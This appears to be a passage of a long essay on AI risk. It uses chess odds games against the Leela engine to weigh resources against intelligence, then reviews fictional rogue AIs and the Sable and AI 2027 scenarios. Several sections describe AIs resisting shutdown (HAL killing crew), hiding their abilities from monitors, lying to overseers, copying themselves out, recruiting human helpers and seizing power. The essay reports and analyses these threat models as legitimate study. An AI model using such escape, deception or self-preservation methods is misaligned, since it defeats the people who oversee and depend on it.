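Material already seemed to be a poor measure of an advantage. titotal won half the games with a two-bishop advantage but about one in fifty with a rook advantage, although two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook. titotal attributes this to the rook starting in the corner and doing little until late in the game, so Stockfish could play the opening as if the armies were equal. An advantage is also worth more to someone who knows how to use it. titotal's father, a strong club player, could win without his queen when titotal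 was a child. The post quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player near International Master level, and maybe 50 to an average eight-year-old.

### Why Stockfish was the wrong opponent

Stockfish looks for the move that turns out best if the opponent answers perfectly. This works well when the armies are equal, but when Stockfish starts without a queen, almost every line of play loses against perfect answers. The engine then has little basis for choosing a confusing position over a simple one, and it accepts trades that make its opponent's task easier. It has no information that the opponent is an amateur who will probably make a serious mistake soon. Its developers also tune it on games in which both sides start with a queen. titotal partly noticed the problem, remarking that a grandmaster might do better than the engine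 at rook odds by setting traps that a weaker player would find difficult.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much this matters by having Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine, play without its queen against a fixed computer opponent and varying the number of positions it examined before each move. Using standard search, it won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions, 35% at 800 and 25% at 20,000. The win rate eventually fell because a long search finds the correct answer to every trap, so the engine stops setting traps, even ones this opponent would have fallen into.

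To fix this, Joshi stopped the search from improving the opponent's replies. The engine makes a rough estimate of the opponent's likely replies from a small number of continuations, keeps that estimate, and spends the rest of its effort on its own moves. Its win rate then rose with every increase in calculation, from 37% to 58% to 82%. Joshi credits the change with about 150 extra rating points in online odds games against people.

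The other improvement was in training. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and a fellow developer describe how volunteers made the networks that now guide these engines. The volunteers start with a strong existing network and have it play one or more pieces down against a second network that imitates human players. Each new version is trained on 100,000 to 500,000 of these games. The networks never swap colours, so the first learns to play well with missing pieces and to expect human moves from its opponent. During a game, the engine can then look for positions where people tend to make mistakes.

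The resulting programs also avoid even exchanges, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). By the same arithmetic, even exchanges help the side with more material, and titotal had used them to beat Stockfish.

### Results against strong players

Nearly all the reports of these matches come from people involved in the project, but anyone can replay most of the games on Lichess. The table gives the human side's points, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. In the time column, 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

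| Date | Human side | Leela's handicap | Time | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | mostly 3+2 | 7 of 10 |
| By November 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15+10 | 3 of 18 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | mostly 3+2 | 4½ of 14 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 4½ of 8 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | ½ of 9 |
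| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3+2 | 2 of 16 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 4½ of 14 |
| November 2025 | Jerusalem club event | rook | 90+30 | 9 of 31 |
| November 2025 | Jerusalem club event | two knights | 90+30 | 2½ of 5 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen, in return for a knight | 3+1 | 20 of 34 |

The Navara and Liang matches, reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), show most clearly what the new training achieved. The two grandmasters had almost identical ratings and faced the same handicap. Navara played an ordinary Leela network configured for weaker opponents, and at 3+2 he won four games, drew one and lost one. Nine months later, Liang played a network trained for odds games and, at the same speed, won none, drew four and lost six.

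*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the match with Lenderman, which came in between. Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The match was unofficial but played at a speed that leaves some time to think. The best earlier result at knight odds and that speed came from another engine, Komodo Dragon, which had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten against grandmasters.

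At faster speeds, even the world's best players did badly. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 knight-odds games before Nakamura tried. Nakamura, the world's second-ranked player, won his first game and then lost 13 of the next 15, including ten in a row. In his *Spectator* chess column, *Man and machine*, McShane (2025) described the 14–2 defeat as a demolition.

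By contrast, Benjamin, a former American champion who had advised IBM on Deep Blue in 1997, won his match. He had an hour for each game, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela answered in about a second. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman as reporting two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws. Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day, the developers let Leela examine 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, and it outscored him from then on, though Kaufman acknowledged that this might be coincidence. The mid-match change also makes the result of the eight games harder to interpret.

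The largest handicap a top player has beaten in a formal challenge is queen for knight, in which Leela plays without a queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. After some 300 games at the original speeds, Leela had scored over 86%, so the organisers allowed one more second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Xiong, who has a blitz rating above 2700, succeeded, despite a losing record on his first day. Draws were fairly easy to get because Leela usually repeated moves when far behind, but human wins took more than 70 moves on average.

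Slow games against ordinary strong players are more relevant to titotal's question. Nineteen such players met at a club in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, with prize money for wins and draws. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela played without a rook in 31 games, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured with Stockfish, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92%.

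Leela did much worse without two knights, winning one game, drawing three and losing one, for a performance rating of 1743. Three of the five games were against children of 12 or 13 whose official ratings probably lagged behind their strength, and a computer crash caused one of the draws. Five such games cannot establish a rating, but they suggest that a somewhat larger handicap can let much weaker players compete with the engine if they have time to think.

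### What a point of material is worth

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* gives a rule for comparing handicaps. A queen counts as 9.0 points, a rook as 4.6, a pair of bishops as 7.0 and a knight as 3.0, and each point changes Leela's performance by roughly 70 Elo.

Suppose a player scores half against Leela when it plays without its queen. If Leela gets its queen back and gives up a knight instead, it gains 9.0 − 3.0 = 6.0 points of material. At 70 Elo per point, that is worth 6.0 × 70 = 420 Elo. The player's expected score under the Elo formula falls to 1 / (1 + 10^(420/400)), or about 8%.

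The rule is rough even for the handicaps it was made for. A human who plays without a knight against Leela without a queen has an advantage three points smaller than in a plain queen-odds game. By the rule, that should be worth 210 Elo to Leela, but the developers put the gap at more than 400. After the Jerusalem event, they also revised the values to about 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, which puts a rook closer to a knight than the standard count does. Playing White instead of Black is worth about another 100 Elo, with no change in material.

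The figure of 70 rating points per point of material is far too low for the first missing piece. It implies that playing without a knight would lower the rating of an engine at around 3,500 by only 210 points, leaving it far stronger than any human player. Yet the developers estimate that a slow game at knight odds is fair for a grandmaster rated about 2,600. Losing the first knight therefore seems to lower the engine's rating by closer to 900 points, and later losses seem to lower it by much less per point of material. Even within chess, using 70 as a general exchange rate between material and skill can be wrong by a factor of four.

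### Who plays online, and how fast

By December 2025 people had played more than a million games against the Leela odds engines on Lichess, about 700,000 of them at queen odds. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on LessWrong, plots the results by handicap, speed and human rating, and its author suspects they overstate the engine's strength. People who start winning consistently tend to stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find the challenge interesting and continue. Leela also moves almost instantly, and many people play as fast without needing to. A reader added that the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch, so players may resign positions they would otherwise try to save.

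The author offers the first two explanations as guesses, based partly on having won somewhat more often than the graphs would predict. One user played more than a thousand games, which clearly distorted the data by producing a spike in one of the graphs. Practice can also favour the human, because a person can study the engine, but the engine does not learn from its games against that person. Xiong said that his many one-minute games against the queen-odds engine had helped him win the prize, and another strong player needed about 70 games to work out how to score above half.

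Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, raised the more basic objection that blitz proves nothing because people overlook simple things when they have seconds to move. Kaufman agreed that the engine's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. He preferred blitz partly because strong players will enter a short contest for a modest prize, and partly because it is easier to cheat with a computer in longer games.

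Extra time helps the human because only the human uses it. Leela examines a set number of positions and moves within a second or two, however much time it has. A person can use the time to check each move for traps, and at large odds avoiding traps is most of the task. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz against players from the world's top 50, and 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, a gap of nearly 600 points. Opponent strength also contributes to that gap, since Leela tends to perform better against stronger players, who turn down the early draws that weaker players accept. Against only the titled players in Jerusalem, its rating was 2417, which reduces the gap to about 490.

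### What carries over to a conflict with an AI

titotal's general claim survived. One reader of the LessWrong post, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without any bishops or knights. Some handicaps are too large even for an engine trained to overcome them.

titotal was wrong about the size of the handicap. The developers rated Leela without its queen at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the speed of the game. titotal's ratings on Lichess were 1200 for blitz and 1600 for slightly longer games. Even with the closest ratings, 1600 against 2000, titotal's expected score would be one in eleven, whereas titotal had won nine in ten games against Stockfish. Stockfish is the stronger engine when the armies are equal, and it beat Leela in the 2025 match that McShane describes, but it was the easier opponent for a human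 with an extra queen.

That reversal is probably the most useful result for thinking about AI. If a capable system fails to get around a restriction, the failure shows only what that system can do with its current training. Another system with the same general capability might succeed if it had been trained against models of the people enforcing the restriction. Such training needs a good imitation of the opponent and many practice games, which are easy to get in chess but harder to get when the opponent is a government or a power company.

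titotal accepted that secrecy, betrayal and new technology would all help the more skilful side. Chess pieces never change sides, but an AI could recruit some of its opponents by paying or deceiving them. titotal also noted that generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered, so an extra queen would have to represent far more than a 30% advantage in numbers.

An AI depends on computers and electricity that people control. This gives the side with more resources an advantage that has no parallel in chess, where a player does not need the opponent's permission to move a piece. The advantage shrinks if the AI has copied itself elsewhere, or if the people in charge cannot agree to switch off something they rely on.

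Extra time could help either side. The Jerusalem games suggest that people do much better against a cleverer opponent when they can stop and check, which is a reason to build delays into important decisions. But Leela's developers had limited how much it could calculate, and an AI in a real conflict could also use the delay. Joshi's engine won more often when it examined more positions. One of titotal's readers expected an AI to think so much faster than people that they would be like plants to it.

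Odds games show a lay audience how a stronger player makes up for a material disadvantage, which the ordinary chess comparison leaves out. The stronger player avoids exchanges, keeps the position complicated and waits for a mistake. The LessWrong post compares playing Leela to playing while tired, because each loss feels like one's own blunder. It recommends the experience to people who are sure that structural advantages outweigh intelligence, and mentions that the author's friend understood AI risk better after a conversation about Leela. People who try several handicaps will also find one at which they win easily.

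Chess games with missing pieces don't show how large an advantage in resources would offset a given advantage in intelligence outside chess. Even in chess, how much skill an extra knight offsets depends on the engine's training, the time limit and the strength of the player who has the extra knight, and it took thousands of repeatable games to learn this. A country deciding how many guarded data centres would offset an AI's superior planning has no such games to consult, and no agreed units for measuring either the resources or the planning ability.

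## What films and written scenarios show and leave out

The chess comparison doesn't show what methods a powerful AI might use. A film has to show some, because its plot needs events that an audience can follow. Fictional machines (the AI characters in films, series, novels and games) therefore illustrate what a powerful AI might do, what equipment it might use, and how people might stop it. Scenarios, which are step-by-step stories of a possible future, do something similar but aim to inform or persuade.

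### Five fictional machines

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. It converses, plays chess, reads lips and operates most of the ship. When two astronauts discuss disconnecting it, HAL kills one of them with a remotely controlled pod, turns off the life support of three more in hibernation, and refuses to let the last, Dave Bowman, back on board. HAL acquires no new equipment, so all its power comes from the job it already had. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock that works without HAL, enters its memory room, and unplugs it module by module while it pleads with him.

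In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the designers of an American defence computer called Colossus fear sabotage, so they seal it inside a mountain, give it control of the country's nuclear missiles and make sure that nobody can switch it off. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a line to it. When the two governments cut the line, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. From then on Colossus mostly gives orders, and people obey because it can destroy a city if they refuse. They install its cameras and shoot the programmers who tried to disable it. Engineers try to disarm the missiles secretly during routine maintenance, but Colossus notices, detonates two of them in their silos and is still in charge when the film ends.

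Skynet, from *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, is another military computer. Its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by firing missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home, then hunts the survivors with machines built in automatic factories. The films barely explain who supplies or repairs these factories after a nuclear war. Skynet eventually loses to a human resistance and, as a last resort, sends a humanoid killer back in time to murder the resistance leader's mother. Skynet knows little more than her name and city, so the killer has to work through the telephone directory to find her. She crushes the killer in a hydraulic press.

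Ultron, the AI villain of *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), can copy itself through the internet and build new metal bodies. It tries to obtain nuclear launch codes, but another AI keeps changing them. Ultron also fits a city with engines, lifts it into the air and prepares to drop it like a meteor. An android on the heroes' side locks Ultron out of the internet so that it can't escape into another computer, and the heroes destroy its bodies in a long fight.

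The Machine, in the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), watches Americans through their cameras, phones and e-mail, and predicts murders and terrorist attacks. It has no army and rarely speaks. Its designer, Harold Finch, distrusts it, so he lets it reveal only a person's social security number and makes it erase its memory every night. Humans must find out whether that person is a potential victim or a threat. The Machine gets around the erasure by inventing a businessman, setting up a company in his name and paying office workers to type the erased memories back in each day. Finch's limits and the values he taught it still restrain it, and in later seasons a rival AI without such limits or values forces it into hiding.

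Only Skynet and Ultron depend on robot armies. HAL misuses the equipment it already runs, Colossus relies on threats, and the Machine pays people to work for it. These methods need far less new technology than robot armies, but the robots get the attention. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons. She recalls that when the institute first talked about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it.

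### What studies of fiction have counted

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, examined such stories in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The report drew on a series of workshops, not a counted sample of stories. It concluded that popular portrayals in the English-speaking West tend to be either far too hopeful or melodramatically bleak, and usually give AI a body, most often a human one. It also expressed concern that attention to humanoid robots would distract people from problems AI was already causing.

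Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who both worked on that report, used a larger sample for a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They surveyed 300 works, fiction and non-fiction, and sorted the contents into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's humanity |
| Freedom from work | Becoming superfluous |
| Machines that satisfy every desire | People no longer needing one another |
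| Power over others | The machines rising up |

Cave and Dihal argue that each hope about AI differs from its matching fear in whether people stay in control. For example, an AI army that turns on its owners has the same abilities as one that protects them. HAL, Colossus, Skynet and Ultron all fall under the fear of uprising, so a viewer who knows AI only from them has seen only one of the eight themes that Cave and Dihal identify.

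Wright (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, summarises a study by Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues. They chose 115 fictional AI systems with the help of critics and writers, scored each on nine characteristics and used a clustering program to sort them into four types. The human type talks, learns and lives as an independent member of society. The machine type runs automatically and does harm because it cannot adapt. "Buddy" systems extend what a person can do, and infrastructure systems manage buildings or other facilities. The human type was the most common, and seeming intelligent was more strongly associated with having a human figure than with simply having a physical body.

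The researchers picked their 115 systems partly for variety, so the proportions can't show how often an ordinary viewer encounters each type. The link between a human body and apparent intelligence is more useful, because it suggests that audiences may underrate a system that has no human body. None of the three studies sorts fictional machines by how they get things done or why they fail. Only readings of particular films address those questions.

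### How plot makes a machine beatable

Films need something to show on screen, so they tend to portray AI as a robot that an actor can play rather than as software in a data centre. Skynet hardly appears in the first two *Terminator* films, and the audience mostly sees the killers it sends. These have to arrive one or two at a time so that an ordinary person has a chance against them. The machine must also make a mistake that the hero can exploit before the film ends. The computer in *Colossus* has no body, makes few errors and wins, which shows that a film can work without most of these conventions, but few films have imitated it.

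Yudkowsky and Soares make a harsher complaint on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that Hollywood portrays very intelligent characters by giving them a British accent, a large vocabulary, some science facts and an unsuccessful love life. It rarely shows someone who predicts accurately and chooses plans that work. Such a character would rule out "idiot plots", which move forward only because somebody does something stupid at a convenient moment. They can easily imagine a film in which a ten-year-old checkmates Magnus Carlsen with moves too crazy for a professional to have considered.

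Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Ultron, whose creator, Tony Stark, tells it to promote world peace. Ultron decides that the surest way to end war is to eliminate people, and chooses the flying city as its method. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a dangerous villain would see any flaw in its plan that the audience can see. In December 2024 they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether Ultron could have used more effective methods, and it promptly gave a long list. They answer the objection that the chatbot took these ideas from the internet by saying that Ultron could have read the internet too.

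Listing better ideas is much easier than producing a plan that works, so the test shows only that Ultron's scheme was a poor choice. The complaint also fits some films better than others. Colossus foresees sabotage, and the Machine's typing pool is cleverer than most of what a viewer would suggest. Even Ultron tried a faster method first and failed because another AI opposed it. This resembles Barak and Edelman's picture of people using their own AIs to defend themselves.

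A film can have a sound premise even if its AI's plan is silly. Ultron was told to bring peace and followed the words of that instruction while defeating their purpose. Colossus is ordered to prevent war and does so by ruling everyone. In *2010* (1984), the sequel to *2001*, HAL's designer blames its breakdown on conflicting orders to report accurately and to conceal the purpose of the mission. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), the mathematician Norbert Wiener drew the same lesson from W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Yudkowsky and Soares once thought it unrealistic that an AI's inventor would be as naive as Stark, but say they have since learned otherwise.

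The films are also right about people's dependence on machines. Bowman cannot breathe without equipment that HAL operates, and the American government has deliberately removed its means of stopping Colossus. But viewers may miss both lessons because the machines also show human motives. Ultron sneers at its creator, and audiences can easily conclude that the danger is a machine's bad temper. Javorsky blames the Terminator for this idea of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", and stresses that real AI systems are not malevolent.

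### A story told from the AI's side

Yudkowsky posted the short story "That Alien Message" online in 2008. It is set in a world where the average person is as clever as a gifted person today. One night the stars begin to change brightness in a pattern, and another pattern follows years later.

The best minds of several generations study the patterns. They conclude that these are successive pictures from a universe with different physics, and that their own world is a simulation on a computer there. They work out how the outside universe behaves and what its inhabitants are like. The inhabitants are not especially bright and think extremely slowly compared with the people inside. They conceal how much they understand, gain access to the outside world's network and get somebody there to make the first tools they need. They escape before the outsiders realise anything is wrong.

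The reader thinks of the people inside as "us" and only gradually notices that they stand for an AI in a laboratory. The chess comparison always puts the reader on the losing side, but this story gives the reader decades to plan between one picture and the next, so the outsiders' carelessness looks inevitable rather than stupid. The story also contains a rough method, which is to learn from what the captors let in, hide one's ability and find a helper outside.

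Alongside the story, Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. In 2023, titotal disputed this in a post on LessWrong. A few frames of an apple fit much simpler theories equally well. The effects that separate Einstein's theory from Newton's are also far too small for a webcam to record, so no amount of thinking could recover them from the footage. The problem does not arise in the story because Yudkowsky decides how much the patterns reveal.

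The people inside the simulation also have advantages that Yudkowsky gives them without argument. They are an entire civilisation, they cooperate for generations, and nobody outside is watching them think. A company, by contrast, can stop a program, copy it, and read at least some of its working.

### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares devoted the middle part of their 2025 book to a longer story about an AI called Sable. The story has five main stages.

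1. A company named Galvanic builds Sable, which reasons in an internal code instead of English, and sets it to work on famous mathematical problems using an enormous number of chips.
2. During this work, Sable develops plans of its own that conflict with what the company wants, and it keeps them from its monitors.
3. A copy gets out onto computers that Galvanic does not control. It acquires money and human helpers, many of whom don't know whom they are working for.
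4. It causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and labour.
5. With the computers and factories that people now hand over, it makes itself far more capable, and humanity dies out as it takes the planet's resources for its own ends.

The story is more specific than the chess argument about what an AI would need at each stage. Sable begins with no property and no hands, so it has to acquire computers, money and helpers in turn, and it needs people for most of the story. This addresses titotal's objection that humanity would start with nearly all the pieces. In the story humanity does, but it gradually loses them without knowing that it is in a contest. Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending as a prediction and expect the real details to differ.

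Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025, objected that its case depends on one AI jumping far ahead of everything before it, and that the book offers little defense of this assumption. If ability grows gradually, earlier and weaker AIs will try similar things and fail in public, and people will have time to respond. The Hugging Face break-in, which people discovered, is at least partly an event of that kind.

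The story also depends on Galvanic's monitors missing the change in Sable, and then on nobody tracing the escaped copy. Both failures are plausible, but a reader absorbed in the plot may not notice that the authors decided both in the AI's favour.

### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to remove as much of this vagueness as they could. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material in a livelier style. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how governments and companies might behave, and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then threw the draft away and began again.

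In the scenario, companies spend 2025 selling AI agents that impress people but often fail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on AIs that speed up AI research. By early 2026, these AIs make OpenBrain's progress in designing AI 50% faster. China's government pools the work of its AI companies in mid-2026, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model. A month later, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a new model that programs better than any human. Its research is now four times as fast as it would be without AI. Later that year, staff begin to suspect that a still more capable model, Agent-4, is pursuing its own aims, and an oversight committee has to decide whether to continue.

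The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and its next AI wins the trust of the government and the armed forces, makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and manages a fast-growing robot economy. People live in luxury and grow more confident with each week that passes without treachery. In 2030 the AI kills them because they are in its way. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to pause. Investigators catch Agent-4 lying about its research and shut it down, and the company replaces it with a model whose reasoning people can read.

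AI 2027 gives dates and quantities that readers can check, unlike the stories of the Terminator and Sable. It also offers a reason why intelligent people might not stop. OpenBrain's leaders think China is only a few months behind, so they see each delay as more dangerous than the next step. In the race ending, the AI doesn't need to defeat people in a battle with robots, because they have already given it most of what it needs.

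Critics have attacked both the story and its presentation. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found valid concerns in the story but called it "a work of fiction". *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* argues that the supporting research creates an illusion of rigour, and that speculation presented this way could distort public understanding and policy. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, objects to how quickly institutions give way in the story. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Castagna says that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that took decades to form.

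Readers also took the title for a firm date. The authors later added a note saying that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their medians (the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late) were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests treating the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile for speed. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because it would have been annoying to change.

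### How the dated predictions have fared

AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, has graded it several times. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers the first year, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers the period to August. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a check by *MIT Technology Review* that covers the last months of 2026. The table combines some of their results.

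| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | reached by October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate at $18 billion | 2025 | about $20 billion |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | late 2025 | 0–2 months among American companies |
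| Best Chinese models about six months behind | mid-2026 | about four months on one index |
| China pools its AI companies' work | mid-2026 | no sign of it |
| American stock market up 30% | late 2026 | wrong |
| 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington | late 2026 | has not happened |

The authors summarise their numerical predictions by estimating how fast reality has moved compared with the scenario. In early 2026 they put it at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70–90%. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent count, found that 27 of 53 predictions were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track a year after the scenario's publication. Four were behind, and the other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable.

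In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. They calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. They now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

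Their forecasts had gone the other way for most of the previous year. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and put superintelligence at 2034. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed the most cautious of the original estimates, noted that the others had moved much closer to its own date of about 2032. By April, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Revising forecasts in response to evidence is sensible, but such large swings in eleven months show how unreliable any one of the dates was.

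The scenario's predictions have been more accurate about technology than about society. *MIT Technology Review* found them largely correct about company revenue, electricity use, spending on data centres, and AI's skill at coding and hacking. The authors say their biggest error was about public attention, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase in concern about AI. They suspect the survey was a poor choice. One reader disagreed, pointing out that most of the public had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in and that most of those who had heard of it dismissed it as hype.

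Much of this record tests the scenario's easier predictions, which extend trends in revenue or chip production for 18 months. Getting these right is still a respectable achievement, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. The events that make the scenario frightening, such as an AI that deceives its makers for years, are set at dates that have not yet arrived. A percentage of "pace" also assumes that reality is following the scenario's path, only faster or slower, which doesn't suit a prediction like the pooling of China's AI companies, since that may never happen at all.

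The November figures are also limited because METR measured only the automation of AI research, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. An AI that is superb at designing other AIs might still lack the data it needs to outdo experts in medicine, law or manufacturing. The scenario assumes that going from one to the other takes only months. People who expect a slower future mostly disagree about that step, so METR's estimate gives them no reason to change their minds.

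### Why detail persuades while lowering the odds

Every added event makes a story less likely to come true as told, because each is another thing that could turn out differently. Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each is 80% likely provided that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. A reader who finds every step convincing may come away thinking the ending is about 80% likely, when on these numbers the sequence will probably fail somewhere. With steps of 90% the answer is 53%, and with steps of 70% it is 12%.

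People tend to judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail, although added detail cannot make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this with 115 professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The invasion and the break together cannot be more likely than the break alone, but the forecasters gave them an average probability of 0.47%, against 0.14% for the break alone. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine, although it also narrowed the ways in which the break could happen.

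Scenario writers need to show how one event causes the next, because a reader who can't follow the steps will stop reading. The footnotes and chip counts in *AI 2027* make its steps easier to check and also easier to believe. A reader might reasonably trust its figure for computing power and then also trust its account of a secret bargain between two AIs, for which no comparable data exist.

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's stages can also mislead. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky uses the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Listing many stages and giving each a modest probability can make almost anything look impossible. But a candidate who has survived three stages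 is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the chances at the later ones should rise. Likewise, an AI that has deceived its makers and escaped has shown an ability that should raise estimates of what it will manage next.

Defenders of scenarios reply more generally that a story is one example among many possible paths. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe theirs as "one of many possible futures". The chess engine Stockfish will almost certainly beat a beginner, even though any particular winning sequence of moves is extremely improbable, because so many sequences end in a win. If ten mutually exclusive paths lead to an outcome, each with a 3% chance, the outcome has a 30% chance, and refuting one path removes only 3 percentage points.

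Past games supply the total for chess, but for AI someone has to estimate it, and the estimate has to include other futures too. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a scenario in which AI hits a hard limit once it has used up the good data on the internet, and agents keep losing track of long tasks. Progress in 2026 has made this scenario look much less likely, but the story is no less coherent. *MIT Technology Review* cites a Forecasting Research Institute estimate of a 6% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

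Separate paths to disaster also often share steps, and their combined probability cannot exceed the probability of the steps they share. Suppose that every path requires an AI with aims its makers did not intend, which someone rates at 50%, and also requires people to miss the problem until they can no longer stop it, rated at 40% if the first is true. The total then cannot exceed 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, however many paths there are. In both the Sable story and the race ending of *AI 2027*, the pandemic, the robots and the dates could all change without changing the outcome. Neither disaster would happen if the developers found out in time what their AI was doing and acted on it, as they do in the slowdown ending.

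## Experiments on what texts, films and talks do to beliefs

Extra detail can make a scenario more convincing without making it more likely. Measuring how much a scenario changes people's minds takes an experiment. The most reliable method is to assign people to different texts at random, so that a clear difference afterwards should come from the texts and not from who chose to read them. Asking a single group the same questions before and after is less reliable, because people may change their answers after having time to think or because they can guess what the researchers hope to hear.

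### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment on metaphor, *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), 485 students read a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was a "virus infecting" it. The crime figures were identical. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Of those who read "beast", 74% favoured enforcement, such as more police and harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read "virus". The rest favoured reforms such as better schools.

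This fits Gentner and Smith's account of analogy, in which listeners apply facts about the source to the target. People hunt and cage a beast, but they look for a virus's origin and try to stop it spreading. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that influenced them most, and nearly all the others named the statistics. A 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the same effect in people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

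The original study had no neutral version of the text and did not measure people's views beforehand. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that called crime a "problem", and in two of their four experiments they asked for people's views before they read the text. The choice of word made no difference in any of the four experiments. People favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever word the text used. The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect, so the fourth used 1,026 people.

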